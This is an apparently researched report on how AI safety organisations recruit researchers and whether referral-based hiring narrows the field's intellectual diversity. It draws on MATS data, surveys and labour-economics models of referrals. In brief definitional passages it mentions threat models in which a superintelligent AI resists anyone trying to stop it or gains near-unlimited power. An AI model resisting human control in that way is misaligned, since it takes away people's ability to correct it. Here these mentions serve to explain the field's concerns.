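# Network-based recruitment and intellectual diversity in AI safety research

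## AI safety as a small field, and the terms needed to study its recruitment

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. In practice, the name usually refers to a community worried that AI systems, or people using them, could kill huge numbers of people or take control of the future away from humanity. The community is small and young, and many of its members know each other. Many also joined through friends, student groups, mentors and trusted references. Some critics, including a few inside the field, suspect that this has made its researchers think too much alike.

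### What the researchers do, and where they work

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sorts AI safety work into three kinds. The first is theoretical work, in which philosophers and forecasters try to work out how AI could cause harm before it does. The second measures existing systems. For example, evaluators test whether a model will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and interpretability researchers study the internal computations that turn a model's input into its output. In the third, researchers try to make systems safer by filtering the training data, training models on human judgements of their answers, or finding ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor.

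The boundary of AI safety is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most researchers would accept a definition that includes any work to reduce harm from AI, yet many of the same researchers treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal and leave them to the neighbouring field of AI ethics. The boundary influences who reads whom, who collaborates with whom, and whom politicians call on as experts.

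AI safety researchers work in AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in non-profits such as METR (which tests what the most advanced models can do), in university groups such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a drift away from universities, which cannot match the companies' computing power or the non-profits' speed. A public tally from 2025 lists 70 organisations doing technical safety research, with an average of about nine full-time staff. More than half have five or fewer, so each hire there contributes at least a fifth of the team's opinions.

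### Origins

Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces the first formal work on AI safety to two people in the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It first aimed to build a safe advanced AI, but later turned to the dangers of anyone building one, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In his best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought such arguments to a wide audience, and Burden credits the book and the rapid progress of neural networks with drawing talent and money into the field.

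Much of the early discussion took place online. The encyclopedia article *Rationalist community* traces it from the blog Overcoming Bias, which began in 2006, to Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Readers also met in person, and many in the San Francisco Bay Area shared houses. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction helped them decide to join the field.

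Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, came next. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that its links with the field grew stronger in 2013. The movement brought recruits and a funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which compiles 323 dated events in the field's history, reports that the funder's spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021.

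*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* identifies four channels through which the merged community developed and spread its ideas: online community-building (careers advice and web forums), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Careers advice and forums bring people in and teach them what the community believes. This makes recruitment harder to study, because people who enter this way are selected and taught at about the same time.

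The field has since moved some way from its origins. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, philosophical and strategic work makes up 67% of events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 to mid-2026. The early figure rests on only nine events, and the dataset covers only what its compiler managed to collect, but the direction of the change is hard to doubt. Government money also overtook philanthropy around 2023. Entry routes have changed less. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that a small, close-knit group of donors close to effective altruism still funds much of the training of new researchers.

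### Size and growth

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with ties to effective altruism, reports in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. A public tally lists roughly 400 full-time staff in 2022 (300 in technical work, 100 in policy and other non-technical work) and 1,100 in 2025 (600 technical, 500 non-technical).

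Those totals imply growth of about 40% a year, but some of that probably reflects better counting, since the 2025 list includes organisations that the earlier one missed. A curve fitted to the number of technical staff alone, from 2010 onwards, gives 21% a year. That figure is likely too low, because the method counts every organisation at its present size from the day it opened, which inflates the early years.

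The headcounts are educated guesses from staff pages and LinkedIn, and some are too low and others too high. The tally listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but one of its researchers would have said 18. It listed 25 at a Cambridge centre, of whom perhaps a quarter worked on the relevant risks. Chinese groups are largely missing.

A census of the whole field is under way, commissioned in spring 2026 by MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by the contractor who gathered the data, explains why the field is hard to count. One person was listed in senior positions at four organisations, having funded many safety groups and taken on leadership or advisory roles along the way. Some organisations spend only a fraction of their effort on AI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*,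 considered only the AI companies and guessed that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The field looks rather different when measured by published papers. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 (0.3% of the total) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 count leaves out the last conference. A language model classified every paper by its title and abstract. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. The search will have missed some links, but most people now publishing on safety at these conferences seem to work outside the dedicated organisations. A finding about the 1,100 may therefore not hold for the larger group, and a study that samples only the dedicated organisations will make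 the field look more close-knit than it is.

The intake is large for a field of this size. Newcomers often enter through a fellowship, a fixed-term training programme in which they do research under a mentor. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, and about 300 more will complete fellowships in other kinds of work. That is about twice the number of people who worked full-time in the field in 2025. Many fellows won't stay, but the people who select them could change the make-up of the field within a few years.

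### Terms

*Network-based recruitment* means finding or choosing people through personal acquaintance, at any stage from first hearing of the field to the job offer. For example, Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for the small research group Dovetail, told Transformer that a stranger's application prompts the reaction "Well, now I have to vet you", whereas someone familiar is much easier to take on.

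A *referral* is a narrower form of network-based recruitment in which a current member of an organisation or field puts forward or vouches for a candidate they know, as when a fellowship mentor writes to a former colleague to recommend a student. A student who hears about AI safety from a flatmate and then applies through a public form has come in through a network without a referral.

*Homophily* is the tendency of people to have ties with others like themselves, as when a machine-learning graduate's friends are mostly machine-learning graduates. Some homophily results simply from who is in the field. If 80% of a field studied computer science, about 80% of a member's friends in the field would be computer scientists even if the member chose them at random. Sociologists call the excess over that baseline *inbreeding homophily*, and only the excess is evidence that people sort themselves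 by similarity.

The phrase *threat model* comes from computer security, where, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, it specifies an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In AI safety it has come to mean a step-by-step account of how AI could cause serious harm. In one of Yudkowsky's early scenarios, an AI improves its own design, becomes superintelligent very quickly, and ends up with almost unlimited physical power. A different threat model involves a terrorist who uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen. Researchers worried about the first will want to study what goals an AI would pursue, while those worried about the second have more reason to study how to screen users' requests.

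A *worldview* is the larger set of linked assumptions behind such accounts, about how AI will develop, what matters morally, and which responses work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described one to Transformer: a researcher who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Two people can share a threat model and still disagree about nearly everything else, including how long there is to act.

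### Intellectual and demographic diversity

Intellectual diversity is variety in worldviews, threat models, methods and disciplines. Demographic diversity is variety in characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, nationality, age and class. Employers can be tempted to use demographic diversity as a measure of intellectual diversity because nationalities are easy to count and worldviews are not.

A team can be demographically diverse without being intellectually diverse, and vice versa. For example, one team might have four people from four continents who took the same online course, read the same forum and expect the same catastrophe in the same decade. Another might have four men of the same age from the same city: a security engineer, a lawyer, a statistician and a historian of nuclear weapons. The second team will probably disagree more about what to work on.

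In the general population, background and opinion are correlated, because people with different lives notice different harms. Demographic variety is therefore some evidence of varied opinion, but selection can remove the correlation. Many employers in the field look for *mission alignment*, meaning that a candidate shares the organisation's aims and its view of the risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of men and 20% of women in an applicant pool hold a given view of AI risk, and an employer hires only people who hold it. The employer could hire equal numbers of men and women, and all of them would agree on that point. They might still differ on matters the employer did not screen for, such as method.

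The reverse inference also fails, because a field with plenty of disagreement may still exclude whole groups of capable people. That exclusion is unfair regardless of its effect on the research.

### The causal chain

The worry about recruitment is a chain of four claims, each meant to follow from the one before: the field recruits through networks, entrants resemble the people already there, members hold similar beliefs, and the research covers less ground than it should. Transformer moves quickly from friendships, shared offices and common funders to an "intellectual bubble" in which a few ideas dominate. It gives good evidence of the social ties but doesn't measure what the people with those ties believe.

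Each link can fail while the others hold. For example, recruiting through networks can bring in dissimilar people, since a member might refer a former colleague from a bank's security team. Open advertising may not bring in more varied people if the only strangers who reply have already read the same books. The relevant comparison is between the people networks bring in and the people another method would have brought in.

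Similar entrants need not hold similar beliefs. Two graduates of the same department can disagree sharply about whether misuse or loss of control is the greater danger. Where members of the field do agree, one possible cause is *selection*, which means that the field admits people who already agree. Another is *socialisation*, which means that members' views become more alike after they enter. If socialisation causes most of the agreement, changing who enters will have little effect on the range of opinion, because newcomers will come to adopt the existing views. Some agreement may also be a response to the same evidence.

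The last step, from similar beliefs to narrower research, also has competing explanations. People can agree about the danger and still divide up the work, or crowd into one topic for the money despite disagreeing. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, more than any other topic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the recent enthusiasm for it on Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers, an explanation based on money and influence rather than recruitment. But *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, far too little to explain the volume of papers. Grant records leave out what companies spend on their own research, so Hendrycks could still be right about Anthropic.

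In a simple linear model where each stage affects only the next, the correlation between the first stage and the last is the product of the correlations in between. Three correlations of 0.5, each of which would count as strong in most social research, give only 0.125 from end to end. So even solid proof that AI safety hires through friends would, on its own, be weak evidence about the breadth of its research. Narrow research also isn't necessarily bad. If interpretability is the most promising approach available, it makes sense for the field to concentrate on it.

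## How AI safety organisations find and choose researchers

A typical newcomer to AI safety research hears about the field from a friend or a book, joins a student group or takes a course, does a fellowship, leaves with a mentor's reference, and looks for a job. Personal ties can help at every stage but seem to matter most at the beginning and the end. The fellowships in the middle take applications from anyone and get thousands of them.

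Adam Kaufman's route to the non-profit Redwood Research is an example of how personal contacts and formal applications can both play a part. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, recounts how Kaufman joined an AI safety reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat for student groups he met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. He then applied to MATS, spent his fellowship at Redwood, took time off from his degree and stayed. Kaufman thinks he probably wouldn't have his job without a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub.

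### First exposure

Asya Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds recruitment and training. In 2023 the team surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers. The respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, and some promising people early in their careers. Each named up to four influences, without a list to choose from, and the team sorted the answers into categories by hand. The table gives every main category that at least 12 of the 329 respondents named.

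| Influence | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" (Bergal's category) | 22 | 7% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, which includes LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 14 | 4% |
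| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |

Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

University groups are personal networks, but many of the other entries in the table aren't. Anyone can read Yudkowsky, and the five authors in the table got 92 mentions between them, ten more than the university groups (though one person could name several authors). 80,000 Hours is a mixed case because it publishes advice for everyone and also introduces people to each other. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that a call with 80,000 Hours had connected him with working researchers, some of whom he already knew but hadn't got round to contacting.

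The table has no row for friends, partners or mentors, although "my partner" was among the answers, so it probably understates personal ties outside organised groups.

Bergal warns against treating the figures as representative. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruitment, and a person found through a university group is more likely to name one. Coefficient Giving asked the questions, which may have made respondents think of the programmes it funds. The answers also mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS, which began in late 2021, got only six mentions.

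The survey also sampled only people who had entered the field or come close to it. Many others have presumably read Yudkowsky or gone to a student group and then chosen other careers. Without them, the survey can't show how strongly any of these influences draws people into the field.

Bergal also thinks that people now more often encounter AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many more came to it through effective altruism. Kairos (2026), an organisation that supports student groups and runs training programmes, provides some evidence for this. Many of its recent applicants say that developments in the news, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, got them interested. If Bergal is right, fewer people now need a friend in the movement to hear about the field, though they may still need one later.

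### Student groups, courses and retreats

Students can generally join a campus AI safety group without an introduction, but only if their university has one. Kairos funds and mentors the organisers of such groups, and the number it supports has grown from 15 a semester to over 100. It now plans to start more groups at "top universities", whose students already have many opportunities.

The organisers often act as scouts. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that members of the Harvard group "made sure to bump me to apply to things". He thinks this made him much more likely to do a training camp that led to an internship. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues report that at least 15 of their group's members got AI safety roles that year, which they call an outlier. They advise other groups to look deliberately for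 promising people and invest heavily in them. Students whom organisers pick out get encouragement and contacts that students working alone do not.

Online courses are easier to get into. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, from a 2025 survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, BlueDot's courses were the most recommended way to prepare. Several leaders said that, outside technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience might need only a course or a fellowship to be ready for a job. They also advised job-seekers to publish their work, and to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington.

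Retreats and workshops recruit more through personal connections. Max Nadeau had decided at school that human-level AI was coming, but didn't know that anyone worked on making it safe. At Harvard he met someone who knew the organisers of a small workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the organisers later invited him. Nadeau calls the workshop "extremely random". Another guest there offered him a job teaching on Redwood's machine-learning course, and he stayed six weeks instead of the three days he had planned. The teaching led to an internship, during which he got to know a grantmaker who offered him a job when he graduated. Bergal mentions no open application in describing these events.

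These stories don't show how common such routes are. Bergal says she cherry-picked them, and she was arguing for more people to work in recruitment and training. Kairos, which organises such events, says short workshops are the best method it knows for getting people who have already heard of AI safety to move into the field full time. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each.

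### Fellowships

Open application matters most in the fellowships. MATS is among the best known, and its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Until 2026 each mentor's team reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026 MATS reviewed them centrally and published the numbers in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991 of 2,203. Language models then scored the remaining applicants' materials for research skill, technical ability and soft skills, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors invited 519 of them to a test or an interview, or advanced them in some other way. They put 189 on their ranked lists, and 126 people, or 5.7% of the original applicants, received offers.

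Other programmes are even more selective. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. SPAR, a part-time remote programme run by Kairos, is easier to enter. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places it one step below MATS on a ladder of programmes. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one in twelve.

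Acceptance rates at individual programmes understate an applicant's chance of getting into at least one, since one person can apply to several. The same is true of projects within a programme. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two of its projects and 20% of those who applied to three to five, though people who applied to more projects may also have been stronger candidates. Its most popular project got 249 applications and its least popular got five.

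AI safety organisations sometimes choose complete outsiders. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is by an applicant who won a place with OpenAI's safety team with no machine-learning or AI safety experience on their CV.

Personal ties still enter this process through references. MATS lets each applicant name up to two referees, and mentors see what the referees write. In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, MATS reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of the rest. Experience probably explains much of that gap, because applicants usually get such a referee by working with one. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the mentors, the number and type of referees predicted the outcome only modestly, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

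Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 140 (74%) had no referee at an AI safety organisation. Some of those 140 may have had referees who do safety research at a university or an AI company, which the analysis puts in other categories. Even so, these figures suggest that people can get into a top fellowship without an inside contact. The number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in also barely predicted whether a mentor would rank them.

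Nanda's trainees did have a way round the central screen, because he runs his own selection process alongside the main one. Of the 23 who also appeared in the main pool, 14 failed the central screen, but 8 of those 14 still ended up on a ranked list, according to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, another of the MATS analyses. This might be favouritism, or Nanda might have seen something in their work that the scoring missed, but 14 people are too few to tell.

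Fellowships report good results. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that about 10% have co-founded organisations or research teams. Żurek cites a similar figure for several programmes combined but doubts it, and thinks the true rate may be lower for short or remote programmes. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. We can't tell from these figures what the same people would have done without a fellowship, and someone chosen from 2,000 applicants might well have found a job anyway.

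### References and jobs

Hiring managers put much more weight on personal knowledge of a candidate when they fill permanent jobs. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. He concluded that direct experience of working with the candidate, either the employer's own or a trusted colleague's, mattered more than any other hiring signal, including credentials, interviews and even publications.

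Teichman traces this to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. The MATS *Summer 2026* programme planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows, which gives some idea of how much attention newcomers need. Suppose a team has two senior researchers, each able to supervise two juniors. One bad hire then takes up a quarter of the junior places, as well as time that would have gone to the other three juniors. So the team looks for people who can work almost unsupervised from the start. Independence is hard to judge from a CV or an hour's conversation, but someone who has worked beside the candidate for three months has had the chance to observe it every day.

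The employer also has to know the referee's standards. One complaint about academic references was that "every professor says their students are brilliant." Praise from a known AI safety researcher is more informative because the employer can compare it with what that researcher has said about other people.

Managers have some reason to distrust written applications. MATS (2026) found that the information in its applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but across three cohorts they had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. This result may somewhat understate the test's predictive value, because applicants with low scores were less likely to be admitted and rated.

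It's less clear that references do better. In *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, MATS compared 32 fellows who had a referee at an AI safety organisation with 54 who didn't. Mentors gave the first group an average of 7.65 out of 10 and the second 7.31. Among the 59 fellows with scores from the central reviewers, knowing where the referee worked didn't improve on those scores in predicting mentors' ratings. The analysis didn't consider what the referees wrote, which may be more informative than where they worked.

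Teichman's interviews also have limits. He describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, mostly about technical work. MATS chose the organisations, and because it runs a fellowship, it has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial hiring pipeline. Still, his explanation of why managers trust references is plausible and fits the small size of most teams in the field.

Alex Altair's remark about having to vet strangers is about effort, whereas Teichman's interviewees were worried about making mistakes. The difference matters for anyone who wants to open up hiring. An easier way to screen strangers would help Altair, but it wouldn't do much for a manager who could screen everyone without effort and still not know which of them can work alone.

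A fellowship can deal with both problems because it lets a mentor get to know a stranger well enough to vouch for them. An applicant with no contacts can get in through a public form and leave three months later with a reference that employers trust. Hiring through references is therefore less closed than it sounds, as long as admission to the fellowships is open. But people who miss out on a fellowship also miss out on the reference, and the next employer may take its absence as a bad sign.

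Some organisations want to pass on candidates more systematically. Teichman's interviewees suggested a standard form for mentors to rate each fellow's independence, judgement and speed. Some also wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, though others thought even three months was too short to tell who is truly independent. Kairos is piloting a shared database, Talent Commons, in which organisations can record promising applicants and participants for others to find. People will be able to see their own entries and opt out. The database could make referrals available to people without well-connected friends, but it could also lead successive employers to rely on the same few judgements of a candidate.

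Teichman found that AI companies fill many safety jobs internally. Building safety measures into products requires experienced engineers who know the company's systems, so the companies mostly move their own staff into this work.

### Generalist roles and AI-written applications

The evidence on personal connections is stronger for *generalists*, the field's name for people who work in operations, management, communications and similar roles. They aren't researchers, but their experience suggests what happens to open recruitment without a large system of fellowships to support it.

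*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with leaders and recruiters inside it. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Recruiters spend 30 seconds on a CV by one account and about five minutes by another. Reviewing 670 applications at five minutes each would take about 56 hours.

AI has increased the number of applications and made them less informative. Recruiters described CVs that matched the job advertisement too precisely to be genuine. One phoned applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. A good covering letter used to be some evidence that its writer could think clearly and cared enough to spend an evening on it. Now a chatbot can write one for anybody in seconds, so a recruiter learns very little from reading 670 good letters. The recruiter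 can test every applicant, which is expensive, or turn to people someone already knows.

An open advertisement can also favour insiders. Five people on the hiring side said they screened for shared values with questions that actually measured familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes a candidate had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. A hospital administrator who cares a great deal about AI risk might fail such a screen because they do not know the jargon. Three organisations also had trouble judging experience from outside the field.

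Open hiring rounds attract good people. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready to move forward. At another organisation, people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. The 18 job-seekers are probably more pessimistic than most, since the majority came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team about how hard it is to get in.

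Żurek reaches a similar view from published material and conversations. Fellowships mostly select for research skill, so a generalist's best way in seems to be through personal connections. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, says it hires about 2% of applicants for operations roles, and he expects employers to be even more selective for jobs that depend on specialist knowledge or connections. Kairos and others have begun to run programmes for generalists. If these grow, comparing generalists with researchers will help test whether fellowships make personal connections less necessary.

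### How newcomers pick up the field's ideas

People entering AI safety pick up ideas as well as contacts. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and decides to work on AI risk. The student later builds language models at a technology company and still reads the community's forums after work. The paper's four channels each pass on ideas differently.

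Advisers who help students choose jobs also tell them which problems are important. On web forums, beginners can see which arguments people respect. Forecasting gives people a shared sense of how much time is left, which affects what work seems worth starting. Research papers turn general worries into specific technical problems, and newcomers often begin by extending someone else's work. Prize competitions pay people, including strangers, to work on questions the sponsors have chosen.

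The channels also support one another. A forecast gives people a reason to change career, careers advice helps them choose where to go, and the papers they then write appear on the forums, where new readers find them. Ahmed and colleagues describe these practices well, but they don't measure how much anyone's opinions change.

The same channels let newcomers build a reputation. Anyone can post on LessWrong, and a good post can get the attention of people who would never have read the author's CV. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. Transformer reports that even people who work on alignment professionally must win "significant trust" from existing members to join, chiefly by posting good work on LessWrong.

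Employers and fellowships may select for the ideas that these channels spread. MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank the risks from AI, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth.

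This is among the most direct signs the field has produced of selection for shared threat models, and it comes from an open process in which applicants didn't need personal connections. Part of it may have a more innocent explanation. People who know the field well are likely to give the expected answer, and they may also be better at the research. Most of the gap arose before the mentors saw the applications. But MATS describes the question as an effective screen that uses few resources, and recommends keeping it. An applicant who lists the risks in an unusual order, for good reasons, would presumably score as badly as one who hasn't thought about them. If screens like this are common, replacing referrals with open calls won't by itself bring in people who see the dangers differently.

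### The missing figure

Nobody seems to have published the share of AI safety research hires that come through referrals. Coefficient Giving asked about influences on careers, Teichman asked managers what they valued, and the MATS figures cover fellowships. It's reasonable to conclude from these sources that references matter a great deal in hiring researchers, but whether they account for 30% or 80% of jobs is a guess.

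An employer could find out how much its hiring depends on personal networks by recording how each candidate first came to its attention and whether anyone on the staff had worked with them or recommended them. It would need this information for rejected candidates as well as hires. If 60% of hires had a referral but only 10% of applicants did, referred applicants would have been hired at a much higher rate than others. If 60% of applicants also had one, the two groups would have been hired at the same rate.

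Some cases would be hard to classify. Kaufman met his future boss at a retreat, applied to MATS through the ordinary form, and got a job where he had done his fellowship. He would count as a referral, an open applicant or an internal hire, depending on which step the employer recorded.

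## Why employers rely on references, and what references miss

An employer wants to know how well each applicant will do the job, but usually can't find out until after hiring someone. Asking the applicants doesn't help much, because weak ones will describe themselves in the same terms as strong ones. A reference comes from someone who has already seen the candidate work. AI safety managers told John Teichman how much they value this, and they are not unusual. According to IZA World of Labor's *How do social networks affect labor markets*, researchers consistently find that 30% to 50% of workers say they got their current job through a referral.

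Referrals could help an employer in at least two ways. Good workers may know other good workers, so a good employee's friend is more likely to be good than a stranger is. The referrer may also know something about the candidate that a CV or interview wouldn't reveal. Each of these puts capable people without contacts at a disadvantage, for a different reason.

### Montgomery's model

Montgomery (1991), in *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes*, modeled a labor market in which good workers tend to know other good workers. The employer in the model infers a candidate's ability from the referrer's own ability, and the referrer never describes the candidate's.

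The model has two generations of workers. Half of each generation is productive, but employers can't tell which half before hiring.

1. Each firm hires a first-generation worker on the open market. These workers all earn the same wage, because they all look the same. The firm then finds out how productive its worker is.
2. Some of these workers know someone in the second generation, who is more likely than not to be of the same type.
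3. A firm with a productive worker sends a job offer through that worker to the acquaintance. A firm with an unproductive worker doesn't, because that worker's acquaintance is a worse bet than a stranger.
4. Second-generation workers take the best offer they get. Anyone without an offer goes to the open market, where firms pay the average productivity of the people they find there.

Firms that hire through referrals profit because they get better workers than average and only have to outbid the open market and any other firm that has reached the same person. The referred workers gain too, because their offers are above the market wage.

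Referrals hurt the people left on the open market. Suppose there are 100 newcomers, 50 of them productive, and 50 productive employees each pass a job offer to a different newcomer, who is also productive 80% of the time. (The actual model is more complicated because some newcomers get several offers.) Forty productive newcomers and ten unproductive ones then get offers, leaving ten productive and forty unproductive people on the open market. An employer who hires there now has a 20% chance of getting a productive worker, down from 50%, and will offer lower wages as a result. The ten productive people without contacts are as good as the forty who got referrals, yet employers have a sound reason to think each of them is probably unproductive.

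The damage depends on people tending to know others of similar ability (homophily). If whom people knew were unrelated to ability, 25 of each type would remain and the open market would be no worse than before. In Montgomery's model, outsiders' wages fall as networks become denser or more sorted by ability.

AI safety probably isn't an extreme case, because its open hiring rounds still attract plenty of capable people.

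### Two equal candidates

Candidates without contacts can lose out even if they are just as good as everyone else, because the employer knows less about them. Brown, Setren and Topa (2014), in *Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches*, explain that the noisier an employer's information about a candidate is, the more the employer relies on what it knows about candidates in general.

Suppose that ability in the applicant pool has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An interview score equals the candidate's true ability plus a random error with variance 3. A trusted reference gives the same kind of score, but with an error variance of 1. A very high score is often partly luck, so a sensible employer adjusts both scores toward the average. The best estimate is an average that weights each piece of information by the inverse of its variance. The assumption that the candidate is average gets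 a weight of 1, the interview 1/3, and the reference 1.

Suppose two candidates are both 2 standard deviations above average, but only one has a reference. Each scores 2 on average on whatever measures the employer has. The employer's estimate averages (1/3 × 2) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.50 for the candidate with only an interview, and (1/3 × 2 + 1 × 2) ÷ (1 + 1/3 + 1) = 1.14 for the candidate who also has a reference. The employer has no prejudice and applies the same rule to both, but still ranks the candidate with a reference well above the other.

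The difference grows when the employer sets a high bar. The table shows what happens if the employer accepts only candidates with an estimate above 1. It assumes that ability and errors are normally distributed and that people with and without references are equally able on the whole.

| | Interview only | Interview and reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for a candidate 2 standard deviations above average | 0.50 | 1.14 |
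| That candidate's chance of acceptance | 12% | 61% |
| Share of all candidates accepted | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Average true ability of those accepted | 1.19 | 1.35 |

The reference gives as much information as three more independent interviews of the same quality, so an employer with time for extra interviews could close the gap. References also lower the estimates of weak candidates. Someone 2 standard deviations *below* average would get an average estimate of −0.50 from an interview alone and −1.14 from an interview and an honest reference. An employer that wanted only to avoid the worst applicants would therefore turn away candidates with references more often than those without. But AI safety organisations mostly pick a few people from hundreds, and then being well known helps a good candidate.

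All this assumes the referee is honest. If a referee exaggerates by one standard deviation and the employer doesn't realise, the estimate rises by 0.43, which is most of the advantage the honest reference gave.

The last two rows of the table matter for interpreting real hiring data. Better information alone can make referred candidates four times as likely to get the job, so a high success rate isn't evidence of favouritism. Performance after hiring is more revealing, because referred hires should do at least as well as the others if employers are using good information, but worse if employers are lowering their standards for friends.

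### Referrals in ordinary jobs

Brown and colleagues tracked 62,127 applications for 315 posts at a US financial company with between 2,000 and 5,000 staff. Nobody seems to have published similar records for AI safety. Referred candidates made up 6% of applicants, 21% of interviewees and 29% of hires, so the company hired them at roughly six times the rate of other applicants. Among interviewees, referred candidates were about 14 percentage points more likely to receive an offer than those who had applied through a job board, after allowing for differences between the posts.

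The company paid referred hires 2.1% more at first. The gap had closed by the third year, and from the fifth year the non-referred staff earned more. This doesn't fit well with Montgomery's explanation, in which referred workers are better on average and should keep earning more. It fits better with the idea that the company began with more accurate information about referred hires and gradually learned about everyone else. Promotions also support this idea, since referred staff were promoted at a slightly lower rate, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

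Referred staff were only 84% as likely as other staff to leave in a given period, and this advantage didn't fade, as the information story predicts it should. The late reversal in pay could also mean that some were hired through favouritism and that the company eventually noticed. The study covers one firm, and Brown and colleagues don't claim that the referrals caused any of these differences.

Burks and colleagues (2015) studied nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants had similar skills to other applicants but were more likely to get an offer and more likely to accept it. Once hired, they were much less likely to quit. Their productivity was about the same on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred workers in high technology produced more patents. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals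 in developed countries*, lists lower turnover among the possible benefits of referrals, but only "possibly higher productivity".

Both company studies are limited because researchers can observe performance only for people the firm chose to hire. Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment*, avoided this problem by hiring workers themselves on an online labour market, asking them to refer others, and then hiring every applicant, referred or not. J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market* gives the sample as 1,266 workers, including the referrers.

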